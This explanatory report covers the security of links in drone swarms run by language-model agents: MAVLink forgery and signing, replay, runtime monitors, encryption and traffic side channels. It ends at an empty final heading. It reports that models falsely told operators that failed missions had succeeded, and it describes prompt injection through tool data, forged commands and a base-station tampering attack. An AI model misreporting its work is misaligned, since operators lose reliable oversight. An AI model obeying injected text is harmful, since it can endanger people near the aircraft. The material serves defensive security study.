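# Cybersecurity of command and communication links in drone swarms controlled by language models

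## What is a drone swarm controlled by a language model, and which links does it depend on?

A drone swarm is a group of drones that share a task and adjust to one another by exchanging messages. Swarms suit work such as surveying crops, searching for missing people or inspecting power lines, because several drones cover the ground faster than one and the mission can continue if one is lost. Iannoli notes in *Autonomous Control of Drone Swarms Using AI Agents*, a master's thesis from the University of Bologna, that many existing swarms depend on software written for one application, which is hard to reuse when the aircraft or the mission changes.

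A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots, offers a way round this. The operator types or speaks a request in ordinary language. The model works out what has to happen, sends other software structured requests one step at a time, and reads the reports that come back before choosing the next step. A model run in this loop is an LLM agent, and each structured request, such as "take off" or "fly to this point", is a tool call.

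Controlling a swarm with a language model adds connections that an ordinary swarm does not have, and some of them cross open air or the public internet. Emami, Taheri and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Centric Agentic AI for UAV Swarms*, warn that this arrangement enlarges the attack surface, the set of places where an attacker can try to get in. How much that matters depends on which connections the swarm has and what each one carries.

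### Who is building such swarms

The largest public effort is a U.S. military contest with up to $100 million in awards. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit opened it in January 2026 with the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and the Navy. The unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) calls for an "orchestrator", software that turns a commander's voice, text or touch input into instructions for vehicles of many makes. Companies compete in a series of increasingly hard sprints, and those that fail one are eliminated.

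OpenAI has a role in the Pentagon's drone swarm contest, though apparently a narrow one. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reported that the company partnered with two defence firms that the Pentagon had selected to compete. Unnamed people familiar with the matter said that its technology would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, its weapons or its targeting. Even this role is sensitive for security, because anyone who can alter the translated instructions can change the swarm's orders. Google also entered the contest but withdrew on 11 February, after its submission had succeeded. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reported that an internal ethics review preceded the decision.

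The contest has no public result yet. The Department of War promised to publish the results once the challenge is complete, in an announcement of 19 November 2026 carried in Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). Neither official announcement describes the radios, the encryption or where the model runs, so anyone examining the links has to turn to academic systems.

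In *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm*, Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues (2026) had six language models control a swarm of ten simulated drones. Each model attempted four missions ten times each, without human intervention or an attacker. The best performer, GLM 4.7, covered a rectangular area in all ten attempts when it had a planning tool to compute the positions. In nine of ten attempts at another mission, it correctly decided from ground sensors whether to irrigate a field and then landed every drone. Flying into a star formation was harder, partly because the experimenters assigned positions so that paths would tend to cross, and no model succeeded more than six times in ten. In the area mission, GPT 5.2 often reached the right places but failed to land and disarm the whole swarm, so it succeeded only twice.

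All six models date from 2025, so those percentages are a poor guide to how current models would perform. They still provide a baseline, because such a swarm can fail without being attacked, and an operator who sees a drone fail to land may have trouble telling an ordinary error from an intrusion.

### What the model does and what the autopilot does

When a language model controls a drone, the autopilot still flies the aircraft. This onboard software keeps it stable and carries out movement commands. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) details this division of labour for DroneServer, a system that lets any model capable of tool calls command aircraft running ArduPilot or PX4, the two dominant open-source autopilots. Ramos Silva and Burke tested DroneServer in 1,037 scored trials, 1,010 in simulation and 27 on small quadcopters in netted cages. Each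 trial used a single aircraft rather than a swarm, but a swarm needs the same chain of software for every drone.

In that chain, the autopilot estimates the aircraft's position and corrects its attitude hundreds of times a second. It also runs the failsafes, which are automatic responses to faults, such as landing when the link is lost. The language model is much slower. Its median time per turn ranged from 0.6 to 3.1 seconds depending on the model, with no upper bound on how long a turn could take. A drone moving at 5 metres per second covers between 3 and 16 metres in that median time. The model therefore interprets the request and puts the steps in order, while lower-level code handles balance, exact trajectories and split-second reactions.

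A language model is also bad at waiting for a set length of time. When Ramos Silva and Burke asked models to hold a simulated aircraft in the air for about ten seconds, only 26 of 110 trials came within two seconds of that. A model can let time pass only by making another tool call, so the length of the hold depends on how many calls it makes and how long each takes.

The model receives information about the aircraft only through telemetry, the drone's reports of its position, battery and so on, which arrives as the result of a tool call. Only the text of the conversation carries over between turns, and the software around the model resends it each time. In Iannoli and colleagues' accounting, each request contains the standing instructions, the mission, the history so far and the results of earlier tool calls. Someone who can read a single late request may therefore learn most of the mission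 up to that point. A false report that enters the conversation can also keep influencing the model's later decisions, as long as it stays in the history and nothing corrects it.

Accurate reports can still mislead a language model. In 62 of the 124 failed trials in the DroneServer study, the model told the operator that the mission had succeeded. In 23 of those 62, the server had sent an accurate message that read like confirmation of completion, most often the word "success" when it had accepted a movement command but the aircraft had not yet moved. Nobody had tampered with the system. The link that returns reports to the model therefore needs as much care as the link that carries commands to the drone.

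### The path of one request

Suppose an operator types "inspect the north fence with three drones".

1. The words reach the host application, the program that runs the agent's loop. If the operator sits at the same computer, they cross no network at all. A tablet in the field would add a wireless hop here.

2. The host sends the request to the language model over the model link, along with a description of every available tool. DroneServer has 98 tools, and their descriptions come to about 23,000 tokens (word fragments) in each request. The model answers with a tool call, perhaps one asking which drones are ready to fly.

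3. The host passes the call to a tool server. Both systems use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) here, an open standard by which software describes its functions so that a host can offer them to a model. The model itself never speaks MCP; the host translates. In the current version, Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes every request self-contained, so a tool server that wants to notice a repeated or out-of-place request cannot rely on the protocol to remember earlier ones.

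4. The tool server decides whether to carry out the call. DroneServer applies deterministic checks, fixed rules in ordinary software that accept or refuse a command whatever the model says. The rules cover who is calling and with what permission, how dangerous the command is, how many calls have come recently, and whether the altitude, speed and destination lie within limits, including a geofence, a boundary the drone may not cross. The checks add a median of 0.12 milliseconds, next to nothing beside the model's own delay.

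5. If the call passes, the server translates it into MAVLink, the message protocol that ArduPilot and PX4 understand, and sends it over the command link to the aircraft. On the real DroneServer quadcopters a small companion computer received the messages over WiFi and relayed them to the autopilot. Each of the three drones at the fence needs its own stream of such commands.

6. Telemetry comes back along the same route to the model, which reads it and asks for the next step. The loop runs until the model judges the inspection finished or the host stops it.

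In some systems, the drones also communicate directly with one another over the coordination link. The design by Iannoli and colleagues has no such link. The agent commands each drone separately, and any cooperation depends on the agent's view of the whole group. This leaves fewer radio links to protect, but all commands pass through one MCP gateway. In the simulation, a single software endpoint also relayed the traffic for all ten aircraft, so an intruder who took it over could in principle have commanded the entire swarm.

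*Agentic AI Meets Edge Computing in Autonomous UAV Swarms* (Nguyen, Truong and Le, 2026) describes the opposite design. The drones form a wireless mesh, a network in which aircraft pass messages to their neighbours without a central station, using a technology such as Wi-Fi. The mesh carries task assignments, route changes and each drone's observations. At the fence, one drone could learn through the mesh that another has turned back with a low battery and left its stretch uninspected. No single computer has to relay everything, but every drone acts on what other drones send it.

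### Where the model runs

Most of the models in the DroneServer study ran in their providers' data centres. This setup gives access to the strongest models and puts no computing load on the aircraft, but the model link has to extend beyond the site. An office can use a cable for that link. A team in open country will probably need a mobile or satellite connection, which adds another radio link that someone could jam. Nguyen and colleagues cite delay and unstable coverage as reasons not to rely on the cloud in disaster zones.

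Ramos Silva and Burke kept the host, the tool server and the vehicle links off the public internet by putting them inside a private encrypted network. Only the host's calls to the model provider left that network. A scan from outside, on one day, found no open TCP port (the usual kind of entry point for internet connections) on any of the five machines in use. The two researchers acknowledge that this setup does not protect against a compromised machine inside the network.

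Moving the model to a ground computer near the drones removes the internet link. The host, model and tool server can then run on one machine, so messages between them don't travel by radio. The remaining wireless links are the command link and, if the swarm has one, the coordination link. Ramos Silva and Burke ran small models on a laptop this way, but the models failed most of their missions, and the researchers did not test a fully offline ground station. Nguyen and colleagues propose mobile ground stations with enough computing power for full-scale models. In either case, an attacker who can block the radio link between the ground and the aircraft can still cut the model off from the swarm.

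When each drone carries its own model, the model's commands to the autopilot travel inside the aircraft, where a radio attacker cannot reach them. A link to the ground is still useful for new orders and human oversight, but the drone no longer needs it at every step of the flight. The swarm depends more on the coordination link, because the agents on different drones have to divide up tasks by radio. If only one drone carries the model, it must send its orders to the others over the coordination link, which then becomes a command link as well.

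Drones' limits on size, weight and power make it hard to run language models on board, and Emami and colleagues list this among the open problems. Ramos Silva and Burke developed an onboard design but did not fly it. Nguyen and colleagues use smaller models on the drones and, in their most elaborate version, have a larger model on the ground check and correct the smaller models' conclusions. This exchange creates a kind of radio traffic that conventional swarms lack. An attacker who could forge a correction might redirect a drone without sending it a flight command.

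### What each link has to guarantee

Security engineers describe what a connection needs in terms of a few separate properties, and five of them matter here.

- Confidentiality: outsiders cannot read the messages.
- Integrity: nobody can alter a message on the way without the receiver noticing.
- Authenticity: the receiver can establish who sent the message.
- Freshness: the message is current, and not a recording of an earlier one.
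- Availability: messages get through when the system needs them.

One defence rarely provides all five. Encryption hides the contents of a message but does not by itself prove who sent it. A message authentication code, a short tag computed with a secret key, shows that a message came from a key holder and that nobody altered it. However, an attacker can record a genuine order to land, including its tag, and send it again later. Stopping this replay requires another safeguard, such as a counter or time stamp that the receiver checks. Cryptography does not help against jamming, which blocks a radio link with interference.

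The table lists the links in the fence inspection and the attacks that break each link's properties. It includes satellite navigation, which carries no commands, because most outdoor drones depend on it to determine their position.

| Link | Confidentiality | Integrity | Authenticity | Freshness | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model link | Reading the mission and telemetry in a request | Altering a tool call in the model's reply | Posing as the model provider | Returning an old reply to a new request | Cutting the internet connection, or an outage at the provider |
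| Host to tool server | Reading calls and results from inside the network | Changing a destination or a tool's description | Calling tools from an unauthorised program | Resending a captured call | Flooding the server with calls |
| Command link | Overhearing positions and orders | Altering a waypoint or a telemetry report | Spoofing commands or telemetry | Replaying a genuine command | Jamming |
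| Coordination link | Learning the swarm's plan and roles | Altering a shared position or plan | Posing as a member of the swarm | Replaying an old position | Jamming, which may split the swarm |
| Satellite navigation | None: the civilian signal is public | No separate attack: a forger imitates the whole signal | Spoofing, so that the drone miscalculates its position | Rebroadcasting delayed signals | Jamming |

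An attack on one link can affect others. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure UAV Swarms in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks*, observe that satellite signals are easy to imitate because they are weak and openly broadcast, and that an error in one drone's position can spread to the others as they coordinate. The coordination link may then be working perfectly while delivering an authentic, unaltered and current message that contains a false position.

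The table also applies only if everyone who holds the keys is honest. Wang and colleagues describe drones that pass the identity check when they join but later act against the swarm because an attacker has captured or compromised them. Such a drone can still sign its messages correctly. The language model adds a similar problem, because text that arrives over a secure connection, for instance from a map service, may contain instructions that the model then follows. Security engineers call this prompt injection, and encrypting the link does not prevent it.

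This is why DroneServer treats the model as an untrusted commander and places its checks after the model, immediately before the command link. Ramos Silva and Burke acknowledge that commands sent by other MAVLink programs bypass the server, so its geofence and altitude limit do not apply to them. Any fence set in the autopilot itself would still apply, but MAVLink does not by default require senders to prove their identity.

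## Can an attacker forge commands to the aircraft?

An attacker who can reach the MAVLink interface of a drone with default settings can forge commands to it, because the autopilot cannot distinguish the operator's ground station from any other device. Version 2 of the protocol, released in 2017, includes optional message signing, which blocks forged commands from anyone without the key. Signing does not stop harmful commands from a sender that has the key, and when a language model controls the swarm, the software that carries out the model's requests has it.

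### Why the autopilot accepts a stranger's command

Every MAVLink message has a header that identifies the sender by a pair of numbers, but a sender can fill in someone else's. The message also carries a checksum to detect damage from radio noise. Calculating the checksum requires no secret, so an attacker can produce a correct one as easily as the ground station can. Without signing, the autopilot checks only that a message is well formed.

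According to PX4's *MAVLink Security Hardening for Production Deployments*, a guide for companies that build drones around the autopilot, an intruder can use an open interface to start or stop the motors, replace the mission, change any flight setting, or end the flight so that the aircraft crashes. The intruder can also delete files and open a command shell, which gives direct access to the onboard computer. If the interface is on a network, the intruder doesn't need to be near the drone. If one network connects a tool server to every aircraft in a swarm, a single infected laptop on that network could be enough to reach them all.

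ArduPilot, the other major autopilot, has the same weakness. Its documentation page *MAVLink2 Signing* confirms that other ground stations can send commands when signing is off, and *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025) reports that users often leave it off. According to the same paper, an attacker could redirect a drone while forging the routine status messages that make a link look healthy. This conclusion is based on software analysis, and the paper leaves simulated tests for future work.

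Early fixes focused on encryption. In *MAVSec*, Allouch, Cheikhrouhou and colleagues (2019) describe attempts that used the Caesar cipher, which is trivial to break, and sent the key to the drone unencrypted. They instead built four modern ciphers into ArduPilot and found that one of them, ChaCha20, used the least memory and processor time. They aimed to keep messages confidential, which is a different problem from preventing forgery. ChaCha20 encrypts a message bit by bit, so changing one encrypted bit changes the same bit of the decrypted text. An attacker who can guess what a message contains can therefore alter it without the key, and the receiver needs a separate authentication code to detect the change.

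### CVE-2026-1579: a flaw or an unsafe default?

In March 2026 the open default received a vulnerability number, CVE-2026-1579, after Dolev Aviv of the aviation security company Cyviation reported it to CISA, the U.S. Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The entry in MITRE's public vulnerability catalogue, *PX4 Autopilot Missing authentication for critical function* (2026), states that when signing is off, anyone with access to the MAVLink interface can send any message, including the one that opens the command shell.

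CISA's team rated the severity of CVE-2026-1579 at 9.3 out of 10 on the current version of the standard scale and 9.8 on the previous version, both of which count as critical. The scores are high because an attack works over a network, requires no password or operator mistake, and can give the attacker full control. They do not measure how many owners have left their drones exposed. NVD's *CVE-2026-1579 Detail* (2026), the entry in the U.S. national vulnerability database, lists no separate assessment.

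CISA's *ICSA-26-090-02* (2026), the accompanying advisory, passes on PX4's recommendation to turn on signing for every link except USB. It also advises operators to keep control systems off the internet and behind firewalls, and to use a virtual private network (VPN) for remote access. CISA knew of no public exploitation when it issued the advisory. Although the advisory attributes the weakness to the protocol's default, the only affected version it names is a simulation build of PX4 1.16.0. That does not show that other versions are safe.

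Cyviation (2026) announced a "major security flaw" that required immediate action, whereas PX4's guide calls the open default "intentional for development and testing" and makes the integrator, the company that assembles the finished drone, responsible for securing it. PX4 was also slow to adopt signing. In *Message Signing In PX4*, on the project's forum, John pointed to a proposal that had been open since 2021, and a user named Dagar replied that there were probably better ways to get the protection he wanted.

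The two sides largely agree on the technical facts but dispute who has to act. PX4 reasonably argues that developers need a link that works on a test bench without keys, and that a finished drone may run MAVLink inside an encrypted radio connection, where the missing signature matters less. But owners who never read the guide will keep the default. "Unsafe default" seems the better description, since the software does what its developers intended and a documented setting changes it. Installing an update may not be enough for an operator, because someone still has to give each drone a key or secure its link in another way.

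### How message signing works

MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)*, the official specification, has both ends of a link store the same secret key of 32 bytes. To send a signed message:

1. The sender attaches a link identifier of 8 bits, which marks the channel the message travels on, such as a particular radio.
2. It attaches a time stamp of 48 bits, which counts units of ten microseconds since the start of 2015. At that rate the counter lasts about 89 years.
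3. It joins the key and the complete message end to end and runs the result through SHA-256, a hash function. A hash function turns an input of any length into a short, fixed-length output, and the slightest change to the input gives an unrecognisably different output.
4. It keeps the first 48 of the 256 output bits as the signature and sends them with the message. The key itself never travels.

Written as a formula, with + for joining:

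signature = first 48 bits of SHA-256(key + header + payload + checksum + link identifier + time stamp)

The receiver does the same calculation with its own copy of the key and compares the results. If an attacker has changed a destination, a sender number or the time stamp, the two results will not match.

MAVLink's "signature" is a message authentication code. A true digital signature lets a device check messages without being able to sign them, but any device that can check a MAVLink signature can also create one, under any sender's number. A valid signature therefore shows that a message came from some key holder, as PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing* acknowledges, but not which one.

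To stop replay as well, the specification treats messages with the same sender numbers and link identifier as one stream, and has the receiver discard a message if:

- the signature does not match;
- the time stamp is older than that of the previous message in the same stream; or
- the time stamp is more than one minute behind the receiver's own.

If an attacker records a signed order to land and sends it again ten seconds later, the drone discards it because the ground station has sent newer messages in the meantime. Sending the recording to the drone's second radio also fails, because the link identifier still assigns the message to its original stream and the attacker cannot change the identifier without invalidating the signature. This protection requires all the drone's channels to share one record of the latest time stamps, according to MAVLink's *C Message Signing (mavgen)*.

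In the standard C library, that record holds 16 streams by default, and the library rejects new ones once the record is full. A ground computer listening to a swarm of ten drones would need room for 20 if each drone's autopilot and camera send messages under separate numbers. MAVLink suggests raising the limit for ground stations.

The receiver also moves its own time stamp forward when a correctly signed message carries a later one. It must not do this for an incorrectly signed message, because an attacker could then send a forgery dated far in the future, and every genuine message after it would look too old.

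Restarts are a weak point because the drone's saved time stamp may be outdated. The specification recommends saving the time stamp at least once a minute, but PX4 saves it only when someone sets a key or shuts the system down properly. Most people just pull the battery, so the saved value usually dates from the day someone set the key. Under the specification's rules, a drone that restarts without a reliable clock could then accept messages recorded on an earlier flight, until satellite time or a newer genuine message corrects the time stamp. PX4's documentation mentions the outdated time stamp but reports no attack that used it.

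An attacker who can hold back a message, rather than only copy it, can also get the drone to accept it late. The drone has never seen the delayed message, so it will accept it as long as the one-minute limit has not run out and no later message from the same stream has arrived.

### Could an attacker guess a signature?

A 48-bit signature has 2⁴⁸ possible values, or 281,474,976,710,656. If an attacker without the key sends one forged message with a random signature, the chance that it passes is

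1 / 2⁴⁸ ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁵,

about one in 281 trillion. This assumes that SHA-256's output is unpredictable to anyone who lacks the key, and nobody has found a way to predict it.

An attacker is very unlikely to succeed even with many attempts. Sending 1,000 forged messages a second during an hour's flight allows 3.6 million guesses, with about a one in 78 million chance that at least one is accepted. Doing the same to each drone in a swarm of ten would raise the chance of at least one success to about one in 7.8 million. At the same rate, an attacker would need about 6,200 years to have an even chance of success against a single drone.

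Guessing the key can be much easier than guessing a signature. An attacker who has recorded a few signed messages can test keys against them without sending the drone anything. A random 32-byte key has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, too many to search. But the specification also allows an operator to make the key from a typed phrase, and an attacker may guess a common phrase quickly. MAVLink advises software developers to strip signatures from flight logs before saving them, which leaves attackers fewer signatures to test keys against.

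### What signing leaves open

An eavesdropper can still read signed messages, and jamming can still block them.

On every link, PX4 accepts unsigned status reports from the radio and unsigned "heartbeats", the regular messages by which devices announce that they are present. A forged heartbeat cannot steer the aircraft, but it can give a false impression of which devices are connected. PX4 used to accept unsigned warnings about nearby aircraft on every link too, which would have let an attacker report nonexistent aircraft for the drone to avoid. It now accepts them unsigned only on a link that the operator has set up for a traffic receiver.

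PX4 stores the key on a removable memory card, where anyone who gets hold of the drone can read it. It does not change keys automatically, so a stolen key works until someone replaces it by hand. If all the drones in a swarm share one key, anyone who recovers a lost drone could forge commands to the rest.

A drone is also vulnerable before its first key is set. According to an older edition of PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing*, the autopilot accepted keys only over USB, so an attacker needed physical access to the drone. The current edition allows any link. A drone without a key will therefore accept one from whoever reaches it first, and if that is an attacker, the rightful operator is locked out until someone removes the key file by hand. PX4 tells operators to set the key before connecting the drone to an untrusted link. It also warns that nobody has audited its signing code, although experts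 reviewed the protocol when its designers drafted it.

An encrypted radio or a VPN can replace signing, and PX4's guide treats signing as optional on links that have one. How much this protects depends on where the encryption ends. *When Connectivity Is Not Enough* (2026) describes experiments in which the attacker controlled a 5G base station. 5G encrypts the radio hop, but the base station has to decrypt the traffic, and the attacker altered a command there. The drone carried out the altered command while the session appeared normal at the ground station. A signature checked by the autopilot would have exposed the change, and so would a VPN that ran all the way from the ground station to the aircraft.

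### Harmful commands in correct form

A valid signature doesn't show that a command is safe, because the sender may be a disgruntled employee or an intruder who has taken over the ground station and its key. Researchers call an attack stealthy when every message follows the protocol but the result is dangerous.

*Enforcing MAVLink Safety & Security Properties Via Refined Multiparty Session Types* (Amorim, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) describes three cases, including one in ArduPilot and one in PX4. ArduPilot's documentation says that the aircraft must not be climbing when the command to release a parachute is used, but the autopilot does not enforce this, so a correct command at the wrong moment can cause a crash. In PX4, several control settings can each be within their permitted range but together make the drone unstable.

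The remaining case began as a bug report rather than an attack. Waypoints from a failed upload had stayed in an ArduPilot drone's memory, and the drone began following them partway through a later mission.

One defense is a runtime monitor, a program that checks each message on its way to the autopilot against a set of safety rules. These rules can be written as session types, which specify who may send which message to whom and in what order. Refined session types can also restrict the values inside the messages. Amorim and colleagues combine runtime monitoring with session types in a system called DATUM.

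In their rule for uploading a mission, for example, the ground station announces that it will send N waypoints. Let c be the number the drone has received so far, starting from 0.

- The drone may request waypoint x only if x = c and c < N.
- The ground station may then send only waypoint x, after which c goes up by 1.
- The drone may confirm success only if c = N. It may break off with an error at any point.

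Under this rule, an upload that stops early can never count as complete, and the ground station has no opportunity to send a surplus waypoint. The rule therefore excludes both versions of the original bug, which Amorim and colleagues describe as too few waypoints in this paper and too many in a later one.

In a 100-waypoint mission simulated on one desktop computer, DATUM's checks raised the delay per message from 30 to 57 microseconds on ArduPilot and from 21 to 58 microseconds on PX4. A real link to a drone typically takes 2 to 5 milliseconds, so the added delay would be under 2% of the total. DATUM also used about 14 megabytes of extra memory.

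Writing correct rules is harder. To avoid the unstable PX4 settings, the limit on how fast the aircraft may pitch must be low when two other settings are high. The sample rule in the paper multiplies those two settings to obtain the limit, so the limit rises when it should fall. If one of them is at its default of zero, no new limit can satisfy the rule, so the monitor would block every change to the limit, even a safer one. Amorim and colleagues suggest tuning the formula's weights by automated testing, but no choice of weights would fix a formula of this form, and a monitor would still enforce it.

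A monitor also fails if an attacker can bypass it. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (Amorim, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) considers an intruder who controls both the ground station and some of the drone's software, such as its network driver. The researchers isolate the network software from the autopilot with seL4, an operating system core that has been mathematically proved to prevent separated programs from interfering with one another. Commands can then reach the autopilot only through DATUM.

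Amorim and colleagues sent the monitor the messages from all three attacks, and it detected each attack. The test was narrow because they had written the rules with those attacks in mind, and they do not report how many harmless commands the monitor refused by mistake. They concede that a skilled pilot might want to break a rule in an emergency, for instance by opening the parachute early to avoid a head-on crash.

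With this stronger protection, the average message delay in simulation rose from 3.4 to 4.1 milliseconds on ArduPilot and from 1.0 to 6.9 milliseconds on PX4. DATUM added about a quarter of a millisecond in each case, and the separation added the rest. Amorim and colleagues attribute the separation's delay to the way their prototype passes data between the separated parts, and they expect a more careful version to be faster. They did not test the separated version on a physical drone. *From High-Level Types to Low-Level Monitors* (2026) continues this work with methods for generating verified MAVLink monitors.

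Such monitors let operators add a rule without waiting for a patch to the autopilot. This is useful because the autopilot's developers may not regard a dangerous but permitted command as a bug, and Amorim and colleagues note that few weaknesses of this kind ever get a patch.

### The path around the tool server

The tool server applies fixed rules to the model's commands, but commands from any other MAVLink program, such as a conventional ground station, go straight to the aircraft. Ramos Silva and Burke did not test DroneServer against an intruder using that direct path, and all their safety results assume that no attacker is inside the private network.

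A second geofence in the autopilot helps against mistakes on either path, but it is weak against an intruder on an unsigned link. Operators also upload geofences over MAVLink, so the intruder can replace them the same way.

The table shows which defence would act on a command from each source if the tool server and the aircraft share a signing key and the monitor runs on the aircraft.

| Where the command comes from | Tool server's rules | Signing | Monitor on the aircraft |
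|---|---|---|---|
| The model, through the tool server | Apply | Accepts it, because the server signs it | Applies |
| An outsider without the key | Do not apply | Rejects it | Not needed |
| A relay that alters a genuine command | Applied only to the original | Rejects it | Not needed |
| A ground station under an intruder's control, with the key | Do not apply | Accepts it | Applies |

Signing stops outsiders from sending forged commands directly to the aircraft, but it does not prevent attacks through the model. If someone manipulates the model into requesting a harmful action that the tool server's rules allow, the server will sign the command like any other. Of the defences in the table, only an onboard monitor checks commands from both the model and a hijacked ground station, and it can stop only what its rules cover.

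The tool server should verify signatures on telemetry as well. Some of its rules depend on the aircraft's current state, so forged telemetry could lead it to approve a command it would otherwise refuse.

Adding a monitor to such a system would also add a new source of confusion. DATUM reports a forbidden message to the pilot, but here the sender may be a model that receives only what the tool server returns. If the server returns "success" as soon as it has sent a command and the monitor then blocks that command, the model will continue as though the drone had carried it out. The server has to pass the monitor's refusal back to the model.

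## What can an eavesdropper learn?

On an unencrypted link, an eavesdropper can learn where every drone is and what its orders are. Encryption hides the messages' contents, but an eavesdropper can still detect the radio signals, work out where they come from, and record the size and timing of each message. In laboratory tests, size and timing were often enough to reveal what a language model was being used for. If the model runs in a provider's data centre, the provider also receives every request in readable form, however well the connection is encrypted.

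### What each link gives away without encryption

MAVLink does not encrypt its messages, even when it signs them. *A Passive Software-Radio Ground Station for 433 MHz UAV Telemetry* (2026) describes a receiver that decodes telemetry from a common type of drone radio, so an observer can follow the flight much as the operator does. The receiver transmits nothing, so the operator cannot tell that anyone is listening. In a swarm, the sender number in each message would also let the observer count the drones and follow each one.

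According to *Game of Drones* (2018), the Israeli military confirmed that 12 of its soldiers died in Lebanon in 1997 because Hezbollah had intercepted unencrypted transmissions from an Israeli surveillance drone and learned of their operation in advance.

The coordination link can reveal where the swarm will go next. In a mesh, where drones relay messages for their neighbours, someone listening near one drone may pick up the plans of several.

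An eavesdropper learns the most from the model link. Each request to the model contains the mission in the operator's own words and the state of every drone the model has queried, whereas an observer of the command link has to infer the purpose of a flight from a series of coordinates.

Some of this information is public by design. U.S. rules require drones to give their identity and location to third parties such as the police (Mekdad, Aris and colleagues, *A Survey on Security and Privacy Issues of UAVs*, 2021). The manufacturer DJI had insisted that its identification signals were encrypted, but admitted in 2022 that they were not (*DJI drone IDs are not encrypted*, 2022).

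### Encrypting the links

Connections to model providers normally use Transport Layer Security (TLS), the same encryption that "https" websites use. The provider's server proves its identity with a certificate, and the two sides agree on a secret key that they then use to encrypt everything they send.

A private overlay network can protect programs that have no encryption of their own. Software on each machine encrypts all traffic to the other machines in the group, so MAVLink messages can cross the network unchanged. Ramos Silva and Burke built DroneServer's private network with WireGuard, an encryption protocol for such overlays, and Tailscale, a service that manages the connections.

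An outside scan of every TCP port found none open. For UDP, the other main way of sending internet traffic, the scan covered only the 100 most common ports and three that MAVLink uses. A port scan shows whether an outsider can open a connection, but it does not measure what someone listening along the route could learn.

The overlay's acknowledged limit is that it does not protect against a compromised machine inside it. An intruder on the host computer could read each request before encryption and each reply after decryption. An intruder on a laptop elsewhere in the overlay would learn less. They could try to connect to the tool server, but the server requires its own login and can restrict a user to reading telemetry.

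Some drone radios offer encryption too, but according to *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* (2026), the widely used SiK radio software uses one fixed key for all the radios in a network. An attacker who recovered the key from a crashed drone could read the rest of the swarm's traffic, including anything recorded earlier. TLS and WireGuard limit this damage by using temporary keys that the machines later discard.

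Few operators encrypt MAVLink itself. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) attributes this to processing delay on small drones and poor compatibility with existing equipment. The delay looks manageable with modern ciphers. *Secure Command, Control and Communications Systems (C3) for Army UxVs* (2025) reports that Tüfekci and colleagues compared four ciphers that also detect tampering, running them on a Raspberry Pi 4 (a cheap single-board computer) connected to an autopilot, and found ChaCha20-Poly1305 the fastest. It is probably harder to give every drone its own keys and replace them after a loss.

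### What encryption leaves visible

Encryption does not hide a radio's signal. According to a Hoover Institution note on swarm communications, military sensors are good at locating the source of a radio signal, which can expose both the drones and their controllers. Lower power, directional antennas and short bursts make a transmitter harder to find, but the receiver still needs a signal strong enough to use.

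The drones' movement also reveals information. *Cluster Head Detection for Hierarchical UAV Swarm With Graph Self-supervised Learning* (2022) describes a way to identify a swarm's lead drones from its members' positions and speeds. An observer could try this with radar or cameras, without intercepting any messages.

Researchers have also learned about single machines from their encrypted traffic. *Machine Learning-Based Delay-Aware UAV Detection and Operation Mode Identification* (2019) uses encrypted Wi-Fi traffic to identify a drone's type and whether it is on standby, hovering or flying forward. *Game of Drones* presents a method for identifying what a drone's camera is filming from an encrypted video stream. In *Can You Still See Me?* (2022), an observer of TLS traffic between a robot and its remote controller identified the robot's movement patterns with about 60% accuracy on average.

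### Whisper Leak

A language model produces its answer one token at a time, and many services send each token, or a small group of them, as soon as it is ready. This is called streaming. TLS encrypts each piece without disguising its length:

size of encrypted message = size of original message + a constant

An observer can tell roughly how long each piece of a language model's answer is and when it was sent. In 2024, Weiss and colleagues used token lengths to reconstruct 27% of a chatbot's responses and to infer the topic of 53%, according to the summary in *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026).

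In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether the pattern of encrypted traffic reveals the topic of a question even when a service sends tokens in groups. They chose one topic, the legality of money laundering, and used a language model to help write 100 versions of a question about it. They sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions, and recorded the size and timing of the encrypted replies. They then trained classifiers to recognise the topic and tested them on 20 versions held out of training.

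The score combines precision, the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, with recall, the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and guessing would score about 50%. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. The lowest result was 71%, for Amazon's Nova Lite.

McDonald and Bar Or also projected that if only about one conversation in 10,000 concerned the topic, an observer could catch 5 to 20% of the target conversations with 100% precision for 17 models. They acknowledge that this is a long extrapolation. A classifier that wrongly flags one unrelated conversation in 10,000 could easily make no errors in a test with at most 11,716 of them. At that error rate, an observer who caught a fifth of the target conversations would get five false alarms for every correct one.

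They tested three defences, with these results on versions of GPT-4o mini:

| Defence | How it works | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Adds text of random length to each piece | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Batching | Sends five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Packet injection | Mixes in fake packets, at two to three times the traffic | 98.1% | 93.3% |

GPT-4o mini was unusually hard to protect, and batching worked much better on most of the other models McDonald and Bar Or tried it on. They began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes that August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined, and several never replied. OpenAI's fix, which Microsoft copied, was random padding. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post about the research, describes the remaining risk on Azure as no longer practical.

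That judgement may be too optimistic. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined seven common ways of building a language-model application and found full defences in only one. The attacker first uses the same application as the victim to collect sample conversations and their traffic. A language model then searches for text that would fit the victim's traffic. On medical and legal applications, the attack recovered an average of about 70% of the information in each conversation.

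### Would this work against a swarm?

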